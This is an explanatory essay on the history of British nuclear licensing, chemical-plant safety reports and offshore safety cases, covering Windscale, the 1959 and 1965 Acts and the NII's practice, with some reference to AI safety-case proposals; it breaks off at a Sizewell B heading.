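# British nuclear licensing and chemical-plant safety reports before Piper Alpha, and their place in AI writing on safety cases

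## What are a safety case and a safety report?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. The term also refers to the whole set of documents that contains the argument. The company that runs the plant writes the safety case, and a regulator, a public body with legal powers over that kind of plant, reads and challenges it. In Britain, the operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and the operators of large chemical works write a similar document called a safety report.

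Two British regimes similar to offshore safety cases are older than the Piper Alpha disaster, where a familiar account of the practice begins. A licensing system for nuclear sites dates from 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Large chemical sites had to write safety reports from 1984, after accidents at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and Seveso in Italy. Fire and explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and regulations new to the North Sea followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later described those regulations as a notable example of major new legislation.

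Some people who write about artificial intelligence want AI developers to produce safety cases, and they justify the idea by its record in older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this justification fails if none of those industries' techniques carries over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. To judge whether any do, one has to know what the older regimes required of operators.

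| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Windscale reactor fire |
| 1959 | Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act |
| 1965 | Nuclear Installations Act |
| 1974 | Flixborough explosion; Health and Safety at Work etc. Act |
| 1976 | Seveso accident; first report of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards |
| 1982 | European Community's Seveso Directive |
| 1984 | Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (CIMAH) |
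| 1988 | Piper Alpha disaster |
| 1990 | Cullen report on Piper Alpha |
| 1992 | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations, in force from 1993 |

### Rules, goals and what is reasonably practicable

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) uses factory machinery to illustrate two styles of rule in British safety law. The Power Press Regulations 1965 covered presses, which stamp or cut metal between shaped tools. After the tools were set, nobody could use the press until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This is prescriptive regulation, in which the rule specifies the precaution and an inspector only has to check whether anyone took it.

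The Factories Act 1961 had a rule of the opposite style: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The rule doesn't specify which parts are dangerous or what counts as a secure fence, so the factory owner has to decide both and be ready to defend the decision. This is goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets the result and the operator chooses and justifies the means. Wilkinson traces the fencing rule back to the early 1900s, so this kind of regulation is much older than any safety case. Goal-setting became the general approach of British safety law after a committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972. The inquiry led to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act and the creation of HSE. According to Wilkinson, the principle behind both is that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it.

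Safety cases belong mainly to the goal-setting tradition, though they also have a prescriptive side. Offshore, once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence if it doesn't run the platform as the case describes. If the operator has written that a crew will test a certain valve every week, that test is as binding as the old rule about power presses, except that the company wrote it. Wilkinson concludes that a working regime needs some prescription, some self-regulation, and a regulator with the staff to check what happens on site. He considers the last essential, and believes that even the power-press rules would have achieved less without active inspectors.

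A goal also needs a stopping point, because no plant is perfectly safe. British law requires the operator to reduce a risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a storage tank of flammable liquid stands near a row of houses, a device that shuts off the inflow when the tank is full costs little compared with the fire it might prevent, so the operator has to fit one. Moving the tank to an empty valley might remove a little more risk at enormous expense, and the operator could then argue that the law does not require it. The greater the danger, the more an operator has to spend before that argument works. Wilkinson reports that the people preparing the safety case for one offshore platform noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, where any failure would have had major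 consequences. The operator spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

The "reasonably practicable" test sets no numerical limit on risk, so an operator who claims to have met it is making a judgement about costs and dangers that others may dispute. Much of a safety case consists of defending such judgements. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on what levels of risk to workers and the public are tolerable. HSE (1988) produced its guidance on nuclear risk in response.

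### Sites, licences and acceptance

A major hazard is a site holding enough dangerous material for one accident to kill or injure many people, on or off the site. A drum of solvent can kill the worker beside it, while a large tank of the same liquid can threaten people in the street outside, and the law treats the two differently. Barrell, an HSE official writing while the first rules of this sort were still in draft, described a scheme that would identify major hazards by how much of certain specified substances they held, so a site that stored enough would fall under the rules even if it had a spotless safety record.

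CIMAH, the 1984 regulations for such sites, applied the same idea. The operator of a site above the thresholds had to write a safety report describing the dangerous substances, the plant and its management, the major accidents that could happen there and the measures against them. "Safety report" was the legal name, but officials were already using "safety case" for chemical works. In a written answer on 18 December 1984, three and a half years before Piper Alpha, the minister Peter Bottomley told the Commons that operators would have to submit "a written report, or safety case" (Hansard 1984, the official record of Parliament).

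The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated earlier nuclear law. Under its opening part, *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, nobody except the state's own nuclear bodies could install or operate a reactor on a site without a nuclear site licence for that site. Operating a reactor without a required licence was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. One firm that needed a licence was Associated Electrical Industries, whose research reactor at Aldermaston had just begun to operate when the House of Lords debated the first licensing bill, according to Hansard (1958).

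The responsible minister controlled nuclear sites mainly through licence conditions, which were binding requirements attached to each licence. They could cover a reactor's siting, design, construction, operation, modification and maintenance, and preparations for an emergency. The minister could add, change or withdraw conditions at any time, and could revoke the licence. The 1965 Act also obliged the licensee to post copies of the conditions around the site where staff could read them, since a worker who broke one committed an offence along with the company. Government inspectors, who became the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), did the technical work for the minister, and from the mid-1970s the NII was part of HSE. *Nuclear site licensing*, published by the present nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that the Act is still the basis of the system.

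The corresponding term offshore is acceptance, a regulator's formal agreement to a safety case, without which the operation may not go ahead. Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, HSE accepts a safety case by notifying the sender that it "is satisfied with the case for health and safety made out" in the document. For example, an operator who wants to take a fixed platform out of use must write a safety case for the work, send it to HSE at least six months before starting, and wait for HSE to accept it before the work begins.

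### A document, a power to refuse, and an argument

Writers on safety cases often do not distinguish between the operator's duty to write a document, the regulator's power to refuse permission, and an explicit argument that the plant is safe. These regimes contain different combinations of the three.

CIMAH required chemical sites to write a safety report, but their right to operate did not depend on HSE agreeing with it. The timetable shows this. According to Hansard's *Industrial hazards control*, 29 companies had submitted safety cases under the regulations by 31 March 1986, and another 243 had until 8 July 1989 to do so. If permission to operate had depended on the report, most of the industry would have had to shut in the meantime. HSE inspectors could still prohibit dangerous work by issuing a notice under the Act of 1974. But to stop a running plant, an inspector had to find the danger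 and act on it, whereas under a permission regime the plant stays idle until the operator has satisfied the regulator.

A written report can also be a poor guide to the plant. Wilkinson describes well-run installations whose safety cases undersold them, and bad installations whose documents made conditions look better than they were. He thinks the main benefit comes from preparing the case, which is sometimes the first time an operator has systematically reviewed how a plant is designed and run. If he is right, requiring operators to write a report has some value even where nobody has to approve it. His evidence is a practitioner's experience and a handful of examples, mostly from offshore, so it supports the point but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

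Under the nuclear Acts, the minister could refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it, but the sections of the 1965 Act that create the licence don't mention a safety case. The inspectors obviously needed a detailed account of a reactor from the applicant before they could advise the minister, but the Act left the form of that account to the minister and the inspectors. Offshore law makes the right to operate depend on a safety case that the regulator has accepted. In *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a circular on the successors to the 1992 rules, HSE explains that an operator commits an offence by running an installation without an accepted safety case, but not simply by submitting one late or incomplete.

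An explicit argument states what the evidence proves, which a full description need not do. A file on the storage tank could hold its drawings, the maker's certificates and ten years of inspection records with no statement of what they prove. Someone making an argument starts with a claim, perhaps that the tank will not overflow into the street. They break the claim into parts, such as that the level gauge reads correctly and that the shut-off closes in time, and give evidence for each. They also explain why the evidence is enough, for instance why tests on a new valve still hold for one that has spent eight winters outdoors. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step that fails. Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, and Goal Structuring Notation is one of the standard notations. Feakins and colleagues use this meaning when they define a safety case as "a structured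 argument, supported by a body of evidence".

The law has been slower to require an argument. Under the 1992 regulations, a safety case is a document containing certain particulars, which are listed in the schedules. For a working platform, they include the operator's name and address, scale diagrams and the maximum number of people on board. Only some entries call for reasoning, such as "a demonstration" that must refer to the results of suitable studies. HSE accepts a safety case if it is satisfied with the case "made out", which presupposes that the particulars add up to an argument, but the regulations don't prescribe a form for one. The wording of the chemical-plant regulations has since changed so that a safety report must also make an argument, even though it isn't called a case. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* set out the purposes of a safety report as a series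 of things to demonstrate, including that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them.

When safety cases began depends on which of these features one means. The Act of 1959 introduced the power to refuse a nuclear plant permission on safety grounds. From 1984, chemical operators had a general legal duty to write down their hazards and controls. Regulations made in 1992 used the name "safety case" and forbade an offshore operator to proceed until the regulator had accepted one. The explicit argument is the hardest feature to date, because engineers may have argued this way for years before anyone wrote a definition. The definition that some AI researchers now use comes from a 2007 Ministry of Defence document.

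Feakins and colleagues date the first formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The date fits the Nuclear Installations Act, but the Act established licensing, which it had inherited from 1959. Licence conditions are a possible link to the safety case, since Wilkinson writes that one of the standard conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. However, he was describing the system in 2002, and ministers had been free to add conditions at any time since the first licence. The text of the Act cannot settle whether a reactor operator in the 1960s had to write anything that an engineer would now recognise as a safety case, because that depended on the licence conditions and the inspectors' practice.

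## How did the Windscale fire lead to nuclear site licensing?

The reactor that burned at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, was one of two military reactors, known as piles, that the government had built to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The first started up in October 1950. Each pile was a block of graphite with horizontal channels running through it. Workers loaded uranium rods in aluminium cans at the front, which pushed the used cans out of the back and into a water duct. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the pile, and the air then went out through a 400-foot chimney. If a can split open, radioactive material could escape up the chimney with the air.

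The physicist Terence Price raised this danger at a meeting while the piles were under construction, and suggested putting filters on the chimneys. Others at the meeting dismissed the idea, and it was not recorded in the minutes. Sir John Cockcroft, who led the project team, ordered the filters anyway, but work on the chimneys had already begun, so the builders had to hoist them to the top instead of fitting them at the base. People called them "Cockcroft's Folly" because of the expense and delay. During the fire, the filters trapped about 95% of the radioactive dust.

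### The fire

Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of position, which stores energy that can later escape in a burst of heat. The Windscale operators periodically released this energy by warming the pile until the atoms settled back into place. This was called a Wigner release, after the physicist who discovered the effect.

The operators began the ninth release on 7 October 1957. Temperatures fell in most of the core, which suggested that the release had stalled, so they heated the pile again the next morning. Their temperature gauges were positioned for the pile's original pattern of heat, but later changes to the fuel had altered that pattern, and the gauges missed the hottest parts. By 10 October uranium was burning in the pile. The operators sped up the fans to cool it, and the extra air fed the fire.

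Carbon dioxide had no effect. Water was risky because very hot metal can split it and release hydrogen, which might have exploded. The police received a warning before anyone tried it. The hoses went on at 8.55 a.m. on 11 October, according to Hansard (1957), and later that morning the Chief Constable learned that there would be no emergency.

The smoke carried radioactive iodine across the countryside. Cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk, and iodine collects in the thyroid gland of people who drink it. For about a month, officials stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles around the site and destroyed it, but they evacuated nobody. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons that there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property. Three decades later, a government estimate calculated from the radiation released put the eventual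 toll at about 100 cancer deaths, but studies of the local population have not found the predicted increase.

### Who had judged the pile safe?

In 1957 Windscale belonged to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, the public body responsible for most of the country's nuclear work. The Authority also judged whether its own reactors were safe. Reginald Maudling, who introduced the licensing Bill in the Commons, told MPs that the Authority needed planning consent for what it built, but that the government had laid down no code for safe construction or operation (Hansard, 1959). A 1954 law gave the Authority a reason to be careful by making it liable for any radioactive damage it caused, whether or not it was at fault, but no outsider checked that it was careful.

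The same organisation also had to deliver material for weapons. Under pressure to supply a hydrogen bomb programme, managers put more flammable materials into the first pile and cut down the cooling fins on the fuel cans. Technical staff objected to both changes and were overruled.

Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, chaired the inquiry into the fire. His committee sat at the works from 17 to 25 October, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the published version of its findings. The committee interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October to the Authority's own chairman. It blamed the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. It praised how the staff fought the fire, but strongly criticised the organisation around them and wanted clearer responsibilities for health and safety. The government published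 a less technical version in November and kept the full report secret until January 1988, so Parliament debated the licensing law without it.

When Macmillan presented that version to the Commons, the MP Harold Davies asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that the real experts all worked under the Authority in one way or another (Hansard, 1957). For the follow-up he had chosen Sir Alexander Fleck, someone from outside the Authority with what Macmillan described as general scientific knowledge. Fleck chaired three committees, on the Authority's organisation, on health and safety, and on the technical lessons of the fire.

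The health and safety committee assured the public that the Authority's precautions were extremely elaborate. It also found that only about 90 people with honours degrees or the equivalent worked full time on controlling health and safety across the Authority, and called them "seriously overburdened". The technical committee reported in July 1958 that the second pile could return to normal operation after some changes to its instruments and procedures (Hansard, 1958), but the Authority closed it instead.

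Much of the remedy was internal to the Authority. That same month Sir Ian Horobin, the junior minister at the Ministry of Power, said that the Authority was strengthening its Safety Branch as Fleck had recommended, and that the government was preparing a law on licensing and inspection (Hansard, 1958). The Safety Branch would still answer to the Authority. Inspectors under the new law would answer to a minister, but the law was for reactors that the Authority did not run.

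### What did the Act of 1959 require?

The main group outside the Authority was the electricity industry. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that supplied power in England and Wales, was building large nuclear stations. In April 1958 Horobin said that he had given the Board no general directions about radioactive danger. He explained in an answer printed in Hansard (1958) that the Authority's Health and Safety Branch had advised on the designs and that a code of practice for running the stations was on its way. At that point the Authority's advice was the only check on the Board's reactors.

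The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act received royal assent on 9 July 1959. It required anyone other than the Authority or a government department to have a licence to build or run a reactor on a site. Horobin told MPs that this applied to reactors of any size, because nobody yet knew how small a reactor had to be before it could do no damage. Reactors in ships and aircraft were exempt because ships and aircraft are not sites.

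Among the licence conditions, the Bill specifically mentioned a system for detecting and recording radiation on the site and in anything that left it. The licensee remained responsible after the reactor shut down, until the minister judged the site free of dangerous radioactivity or somebody else took over with a licence of their own.

An Act of 1946 already allowed a minister to forbid nuclear work without a licence, and Sir Frank Soskice, who opened for the Opposition in the Commons, asked why that wasn't enough. Horobin replied that a licence under the old Act might be impossible to change once granted, and would almost certainly not cover a reactor that had closed. He used Windscale as his illustration. He said operators would run these plants for ten or twenty years and might learn things in that time that called for tighter restrictions. This is direct evidence that the fire influenced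 the content of the law, since licence conditions that the minister could change at any time became its main means of control.

The Act allowed the minister to appoint the inspectors who became the NII, but they were hard to find because almost everyone with the right knowledge worked for the Authority. David Price, a Conservative MP, quoted the dean of a London medical school who objected to a monopoly of knowledge that would have to act "both as judge and jury". Horobin conceded that the first inspectors might have to come from the Authority, which meant they were likely to be former colleagues of the operators, even though the Act separated the two in law.

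The other half of the Act dealt with compensation. Suppose a power station leaked and a farmer had to throw away his milk. Under the ordinary law, he might have had to show that the station's owner had been negligent, which would be nearly impossible without access to the reactor. Under the Act, he only had to prove that radioactivity from the site had caused the loss. All such claims went to the licensee, even if a contractor had built the faulty part. Employees could claim on the same terms as neighbours.

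In return, the law limited how much a licensee would have to pay. Each licensee had to hold £5 million of cover, normally insurance, and Parliament would decide how to meet claims above that. The Bill that Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, introduced in the Lords in November 1958 gave victims ten years to claim. By the time it reached the Commons, the limit was thirty years, because cancers can take decades to appear. Insurers would not cover the last twenty years, so claims made then were also left to Parliament.

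The 1965 Act kept this structure, after an amending Bill had brought British law into line with new international conventions on nuclear liability. The minister introducing that Bill, in Hansard (1964), began his account of the 1959 Act with its provisions on liability and compensation. Half of the consolidated Act's 30 sections cover the duty to prevent damage, compensation, claims and insurance, while six cover permits and licences. The main changes in 1965, a year sometimes given for the start of the British safety case, were therefore to compensation.

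### Fire or insurance?

The usual account is that the fire caused the law. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, wrote in an article on the fortieth anniversary of the NII that the fire led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and to the inspectorate.

The timing supports the view that the fire prompted the licensing law. The government had announced a programme of nuclear power stations in 1955 and enlarged it in 1957 without passing a licensing law. Horobin announced one on 10 February 1958, four months to the day after the date usually given for the fire. Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP with connections among power workers, complained that it had taken Windscale "to jog the Minister of Power into any kind of action". Frederick Peart, whose constituents lived around the site, thought that Fleck's committee had pushed Parliament into thinking about safety and licensing, although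 he did not call it responsible for the Bill.

The content of the announcement suggests otherwise. It answered a question about reactors run by bodies "other than the Atomic Energy Authority". According to Hansard (1958), it already included the £5 million limit and the news that the insurance market was ready to provide the cover. Fleck's health and safety report had come out only the month before. Ministers and insurers had evidently been talking for some time. They may have started before the fire, but these debates do not show whether they did.

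Several peers could not see what the Bill was for. Lord Silkin said that he was "completely in the dark", since hardly any private company wanted a reactor. Mills replied mainly by talking about insurance. He said that the Authority was publicly funded and could bear unlimited liability, but the electricity boards had to balance their accounts and could not be expected to do the same. The government had introduced the Bill so that the boards could insure their risk and know its limit. A few minutes later he said that the Bill had two purposes, insurance and safety conditions (both replies are in Hansard).

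In the Commons, Horobin insisted that the Bill was "primarily a safety Bill" and that only safety would count in licensing decisions. Richard Fort, a member of his own party, had just told the House that its main purpose was to lay down the conditions for insurance. Palmer agreed with Fort about what the Bill did and disliked it for that reason, calling it a "reach-me-down commercial little Bill" that dealt more with the consequences of accidents than with their prevention.

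The £5 million limit on a licensee's liability was based on what the insurance market could cover, which suggests that safety was not the only motive for that part of the law. Claims after Windscale came to less than £100,000, and ministers said that £5 million was far more than any likely accident would cost. Alfred Robens, for the Opposition, thought the number must have been "just a shot in the dark". Horobin then explained that the government had in effect asked the insurance companies what they could cover and had taken their answer.

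Macmillan had told the Commons in 1957 that the fire had no bearing on the safety of the new power stations, because they worked in an entirely different way. If he was right, the accident gave no technical reason to license them. It could still give a political reason, since Fleck's committee thought the fire had brought public anxiety about atomic energy to the surface. It also gave an institutional reason, because an owner under pressure to produce had misjudged its own reactor, and that could happen with any design.

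I would not treat safety and insurance as rival explanations, though, because an insurer has its own reasons to want a regulator.

Roy Mason, a Labour MP, read the House an American account of how insurance companies had formed pools to cover private reactors. The same companies had urged their government to impose strict safety rules, because they feared less experienced private operators would be careless. David Price compared the Bill to motor car law, which requires a driver to have both a licence and third-party insurance.

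The commercial stations made some law of this kind necessary. Bradwell, one of the first, was due to open within a few years, and its owner needed to know its liabilities before then. The fire probably explains why the government acted when it did, and why ministers wanted licence conditions they could tighten later. Without the fire, Britain might well have had a similar Act on compensation, but with a weaker system of inspection.

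### The site that burned

The new law did not apply to Windscale, the site of the fire, because the Atomic Energy Authority ran it. Mills explained that under the first clause of the Bill, no person "other than the Atomic Energy Authority" could build or run a reactor without a licence. The Act of 1965 kept this exemption.

Ministers defended this mainly on grounds of expertise. Maudling said the Authority's people knew most about the subject, and that a safety body would have to know as much as they did before it could tell them what to do about experimental reactors. Mills added that inspectors would need far closer daily contact with experimental work than with a commercial station, so the inspectorate would have to be much larger or it would hold up the Authority's research. He also cited the reforms Fleck had recommended and the Authority's existing legal duty to prevent damage. The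 Prime Minister would direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' codes of practice as far as practicable and to keep the licensing department informed.

These arguments suit a research laboratory better than the piles. Windscale's first pile had been producing material for weapons for seven years when it caught fire, and Macmillan had told the Commons that the accident happened during routine maintenance, with no special experiment under way. An inspector could have asked where the temperature gauges were, or why the fuel had changed, without being the equal of the Authority's best scientists. Robens suggested a compromise in which inspectors would visit every reactor, including those that needed no licence. He pointed out that government departments already accepted inspection of their boilers.

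The exemption ended in stages. Laurence Williams, the NII's chief inspector, said in an account reported by Nuclear Engineering International that the NII spent most of the 1960s on the first generation of commercial power stations. Fuel production and reprocessing came under the Act when the government moved them from the Authority to a new company, British Nuclear Fuels. The magazine dates this to 1970, although the Act that reorganised the Authority is from 1971. Part of the Windscale site went to the new company, and whatever the Authority kept stayed outside the licensing system until the government removed its exemption in the 1990s. The atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield came under licensing in 1997, forty years after the fire.

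## What safety documents did a nuclear site licence require?

Section 4 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* required every licence to carry whatever conditions the minister judged "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". The safety documents an operator had to produce therefore depended on what the inspectors asked for. Two inspectors, W. S. Gronow and R. Gausden, described their practice at a meeting in Athens in December 1974, in a paper published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Licensing and Regulatory Control of Nuclear Installations* (1975).

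By then nine commercial stations of the first British type, called Magnox after the alloy around their fuel, were running. Five stations of a second type, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), were under construction. The table shows how the inspectors dealt with such a station at each stage.

| Stage | What the operator wrote | What the inspectorate or minister could do |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Details of the location and the people living around it | Reject the site |
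| Licence application | Safety principles, outline of the design, planned fault studies and tests | Refuse the licence, without which nobody could build |
| Construction | Further design information; arrangements for inspection and testing | Withhold approval of the arrangements |
| Commissioning | Programme of tests | Demand more information and attend the tests |
| Operation | Operating rules, procedures, proposed modifications | Refuse to approve a rule or a change |

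### Site, consent and licence

A company that wanted a reactor usually consulted the inspectorate before applying. It then sent in a submission setting out the safety principles behind the design and how the plant would meet them. The submission covered the parts that held the coolant under pressure, the cooling in normal running and in an accident, and the handling of waste and used fuel. It also outlined the company's fault studies, in which engineers work out what would happen if a given part failed, and the tests that would support the design's assumptions. Some of this work had not yet been done, so the inspectors were partly judging a plan for proving that the reactor would be safe.

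If the inspectors were satisfied, they told the company that they had no safety objection, and it could then apply formally to the minister. The inspectorate had no formal power over a plant until a licence existed, but it had influence at this early stage because the minister would not grant a licence until the inspectors had enough information to judge the plant.

The inspectors accepted a site only if emergency action was feasible for everyone within about 1 km, and if the population and terrain within about 3 km would allow the emergency services to extend that action if necessary. They relied mainly on good design, construction and operation to protect the public, but if radioactivity did escape, only the choice of site could effectively limit how many people it reached.

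For the AGRs, the inspectors compared sites with a score. They divided the land around the station into rings and gave each ring a weight, which was higher near the reactor because windborne material spreads out as it travels. They multiplied the number of people in each ring by its weight and added up the results from the centre outwards. In an invented example, 200 people live in the nearest ring, which has a weight of 10, and 3,000 live in the next, which has a weight of 1. The score is 2,000 at the edge of the first ring and 5,000 at the edge of the second. The inspectors plotted this running total against distance, and it was not supposed to exceed a limiting curve at any point. They did this once for the whole circle and once for its most crowded 30-degree slice, because the wind might carry a release in one direction.

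The limits for AGRs were looser than earlier ones. These reactors sat inside thick concrete pressure vessels and so had no need for external gas ducts that might break. The government accepted sites nearer to towns, such as Heysham and Hartlepool, but still excluded sites in or near large cities. Gronow and Gausden explained that a modest shift in the wind could multiply the number of people to evacuate, and that people living just outside any boundary would not accept it.

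A power station also needed the minister's consent under the Electric Lighting Act of 1909, and the minister would not grant a nuclear site licence before giving that consent. If the local planning authority objected, there had to be a public inquiry. Seven proposals for nuclear stations had gone to inquiry by 1974, and the minister had turned down only one, at Connah's Quay in North Wales. One plan for the region would have centred a town of 250,000 people on the site. The minister refused consent on planning grounds, but the town and the station conflicted because safety policy required the area around a reactor to stay thinly populated throughout the reactor's life.

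### Building and running the reactor

At first the licence carried only the conditions needed for construction. The licensee had to submit design information before building each part and arrange inspections at the factory and on site. Independent inspecting bodies or the licensee's own staff did much of the inspection. Government inspectors concentrated on parts that were new in design or especially important for safety.

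The NII could also stop construction. It did so at Hartlepool in the early 1970s because one of its inspectors was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) a great deal of money. Williams, who later became chief inspector, said in Nuclear Engineering International that the Board's fear of more changes late in construction led to the pre-construction preliminary safety report. If he is right, one of the main documents in nuclear licensing exists partly because an operator wanted to hear objections before it built anything. However, Williams was speaking more than twenty years later, and the episode makes his own organisation look firm. Gronow and Gausden, who wrote soon after the halt, did not mention it.

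As construction neared completion, the minister varied the licence and added conditions for commissioning and operation. A committee chaired by the station manager ran the commissioning and had to approve each test. Its members came from the organisations that had designed and built the plant and from the one that would operate it. The licensee sent the inspectorate a programme of the tests in advance, and inspectors attended the more important ones.

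Once the reactor was running, its operating rules were the main control. They set the plant's safe limits and specified how often staff had to test essential safety equipment. Running the reactor outside the approved rules broke the licence. Before changing a rule or making a plant modification that mattered for safety, the licensee had to consult its safety committee and then obtain the minister's approval.

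The licence conditions contained as little technical detail as possible. The licensee wrote the detailed procedures, which became binding once the inspectorate approved them. Gronow and Gausden saw two advantages in this: operators helped set the standards they had to meet, and the inspectorate could approve a change with a short legal document instead of rewriting the licence. Nuclear operators were therefore writing their own rules, which the regulator could enforce, well before offshore operators did so under the 1992 regulations.

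In January 1975 Alex Eadie, a junior energy minister, told the Commons that the Atomic Energy Authority, though still exempt from licensing, applied the same standards to its own plants (Hansard, 1975).

### When did the nuclear safety case begin?

Later writers often give an early date for the first safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, trace the explicit practice of developing them to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, attributes the practice to the Act of 1965. He writes that the Act stipulates licence conditions, and that condition 14 requires a safety case showing that radiological risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

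This mistakenly applies the present system to the past. Condition 14 is one of 36 standard conditions that ONR attaches to nuclear site licences, and the Act of 1965 did not contain them. The present conditions also divide the requirements differently from Brookes-Mann's account. According to ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Safety cases*, condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 requires arrangements for reviewing them.

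The licence conditions that Gronow and Gausden described in 1974 required specific items, including design information, a test programme, operating rules and emergency arrangements. Their paper refers to the operator's "submission" but does not use the term "safety case" or describe a general condition like today's condition 23. However, the paper summarises the licences, so some may have contained wording that it left out.

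The standard set of licence conditions was probably introduced around 1990. In May 1995 a minister told the Commons that HSE had published the current conditions in its notes for applicants, and he listed the dates of the licences in force at seven power station sites (Hansard, 1995). Six of the seven dated from 1 March 1990. The government was breaking up the old generating boards at the time, and a new company needed a new licence, so it was a convenient moment to give every site the same conditions. The dates alone do not prove that this happened then. If it did, nuclear operators came under a general written duty to produce a safety case after Piper Alpha, and some years after chemical operators had to write safety reports.

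The term "safety case" was already in use by 14 December 1979, when the MP Renée Short asked the government to publish "the safety case documents" on American-designed pressurised water reactors (PWRs). These reactors use ordinary water under high pressure as the coolant, whereas British nuclear power stations used gas. The energy minister Norman Lamont replied that the CEGB would have to submit a safety case to the NII in support of any licence application (Hansard, 1979). This is the earliest traceable use of the term in nuclear licensing, five years before a minister used it in the Commons for chemical works. It is unlikely to be the first, because Short linked the documents to a request that HSE had already made to the Board, and neither she nor Lamont explained the phrase. In January 1980 the Earl of Gowrie gave the Lords almost the same answer, again without a definition (Hansard).

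Today's licence conditions therefore do not support the date of 1965. The claim about the 1950s is harder to reject, because it concerns practice and engineers had to justify their reactors to somebody. The 1974 submissions had most of the elements of a modern safety case. They stated principles, described how the design met them and listed the studies that would confirm this. An inspector could have assembled an argument from them, but there is no sign that the company had to set one out step by step. Habli and colleagues themselves date the conceptual basis of modern safety cases, including the theory of structured argument, to the 1990s.

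### How safe was safe enough?

When the first stations were built, the rule was that no credible fault or combination of faults should release enough radioactivity to endanger people living nearby. Engineers applied it by choosing a severe accident and designing the plant to survive it. For the early Magnox reactors, which had steel pressure vessels, they assumed that one of the large external gas ducts broke, and chose the place and size of break that would heat the fuel most. The automatic shutdown and emergency cooling had to cope with that break.

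The reactor needed full protection against any accident the engineers called "credible", but they could leave out accidents they called "incredible". They might put two almost equally likely accidents in different categories.

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a way around this in 1967. He drew a graph of the frequency of radioactive releases against their size in curies of iodine-131, with both scales rising in powers of ten. A downward-sloping line marked the highest frequency he would permit for each size of release. A designer could estimate both numbers for any fault, plot them as a point, and change the design if the point lay above the line.

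Farmer made his line steep in order to be stricter about large accidents. With a slope of minus 1.5, a release a hundred times larger has to be a thousand times rarer. Suppose the line permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years of a reactor's running. It then permits a release of 100,000 curies once in a million years, whereas a limit that fell in simple proportion to size would permit it once in 100,000 years. Averaged over time, the smaller accident releases one curie a year and the larger one a tenth of a curie.

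Applying the line to one fault at a time can miss the total risk, so somebody also has to add up the risks from all the faults. A reactor with a hundred possible faults, each just below the line, could be far more dangerous than a reactor with one, although every fault in both would pass.

Gronow and Gausden reported that inspectors used probability analysis where appropriate and, for the later designs, had extended it to a range of possible accidents. They described it as "of limited value", partly because nobody had reliable data on how often the components of a complete reactor failed. They did not mention Farmer's line. Inspectors still used the old design accident to decide what automatic protection a reactor needed, but they now also analysed accidents beyond it, to make sure that a slightly worse fault would not have much worse consequences. This dealt with some of Farmer's concern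 about the boundary without requiring a frequency for every accident.

Critchley made a deeper objection in *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (1984). He argued that a catastrophic accident was a unique event, outside any stable series from which engineers could calculate a frequency, so more data on valves and pumps would not solve the problem. He wanted engineers to learn from the small faults and minor incidents at a working plant, and inspectors to look for the human failings behind most disasters. His objection is strongest for a new design with no operating history and weaker for components such as relays, which engineers can test thousands of times. A good deal of reactor safety depends on such components.

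The NII published its own safety assessment principles in 1979. They grew out of its review of whether a PWR designed in America could meet British requirements developed for gas-cooled reactors. The principles gave inspectors general guidance on what to look for in an acceptable safety case, without setting detailed rules or prescribing a design. An undated appendix, *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom*, explains that the electricity company prepared the safety case and the NII reviewed it in detail, advising on any changes needed before it issued a licence. The NII emphasised that the company had to examine all potential fault sequences, and it expected more where a sequence would release radioactivity above the prescribed limits.

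Gronow and Gausden had explained five years earlier why the inspectors regulated reactor design by setting goals rather than detailed rules. Designs varied so much that nobody had managed to write comprehensive standards for them, and the inspectors did not want standards that might hold back better designs.

### Sizewell B

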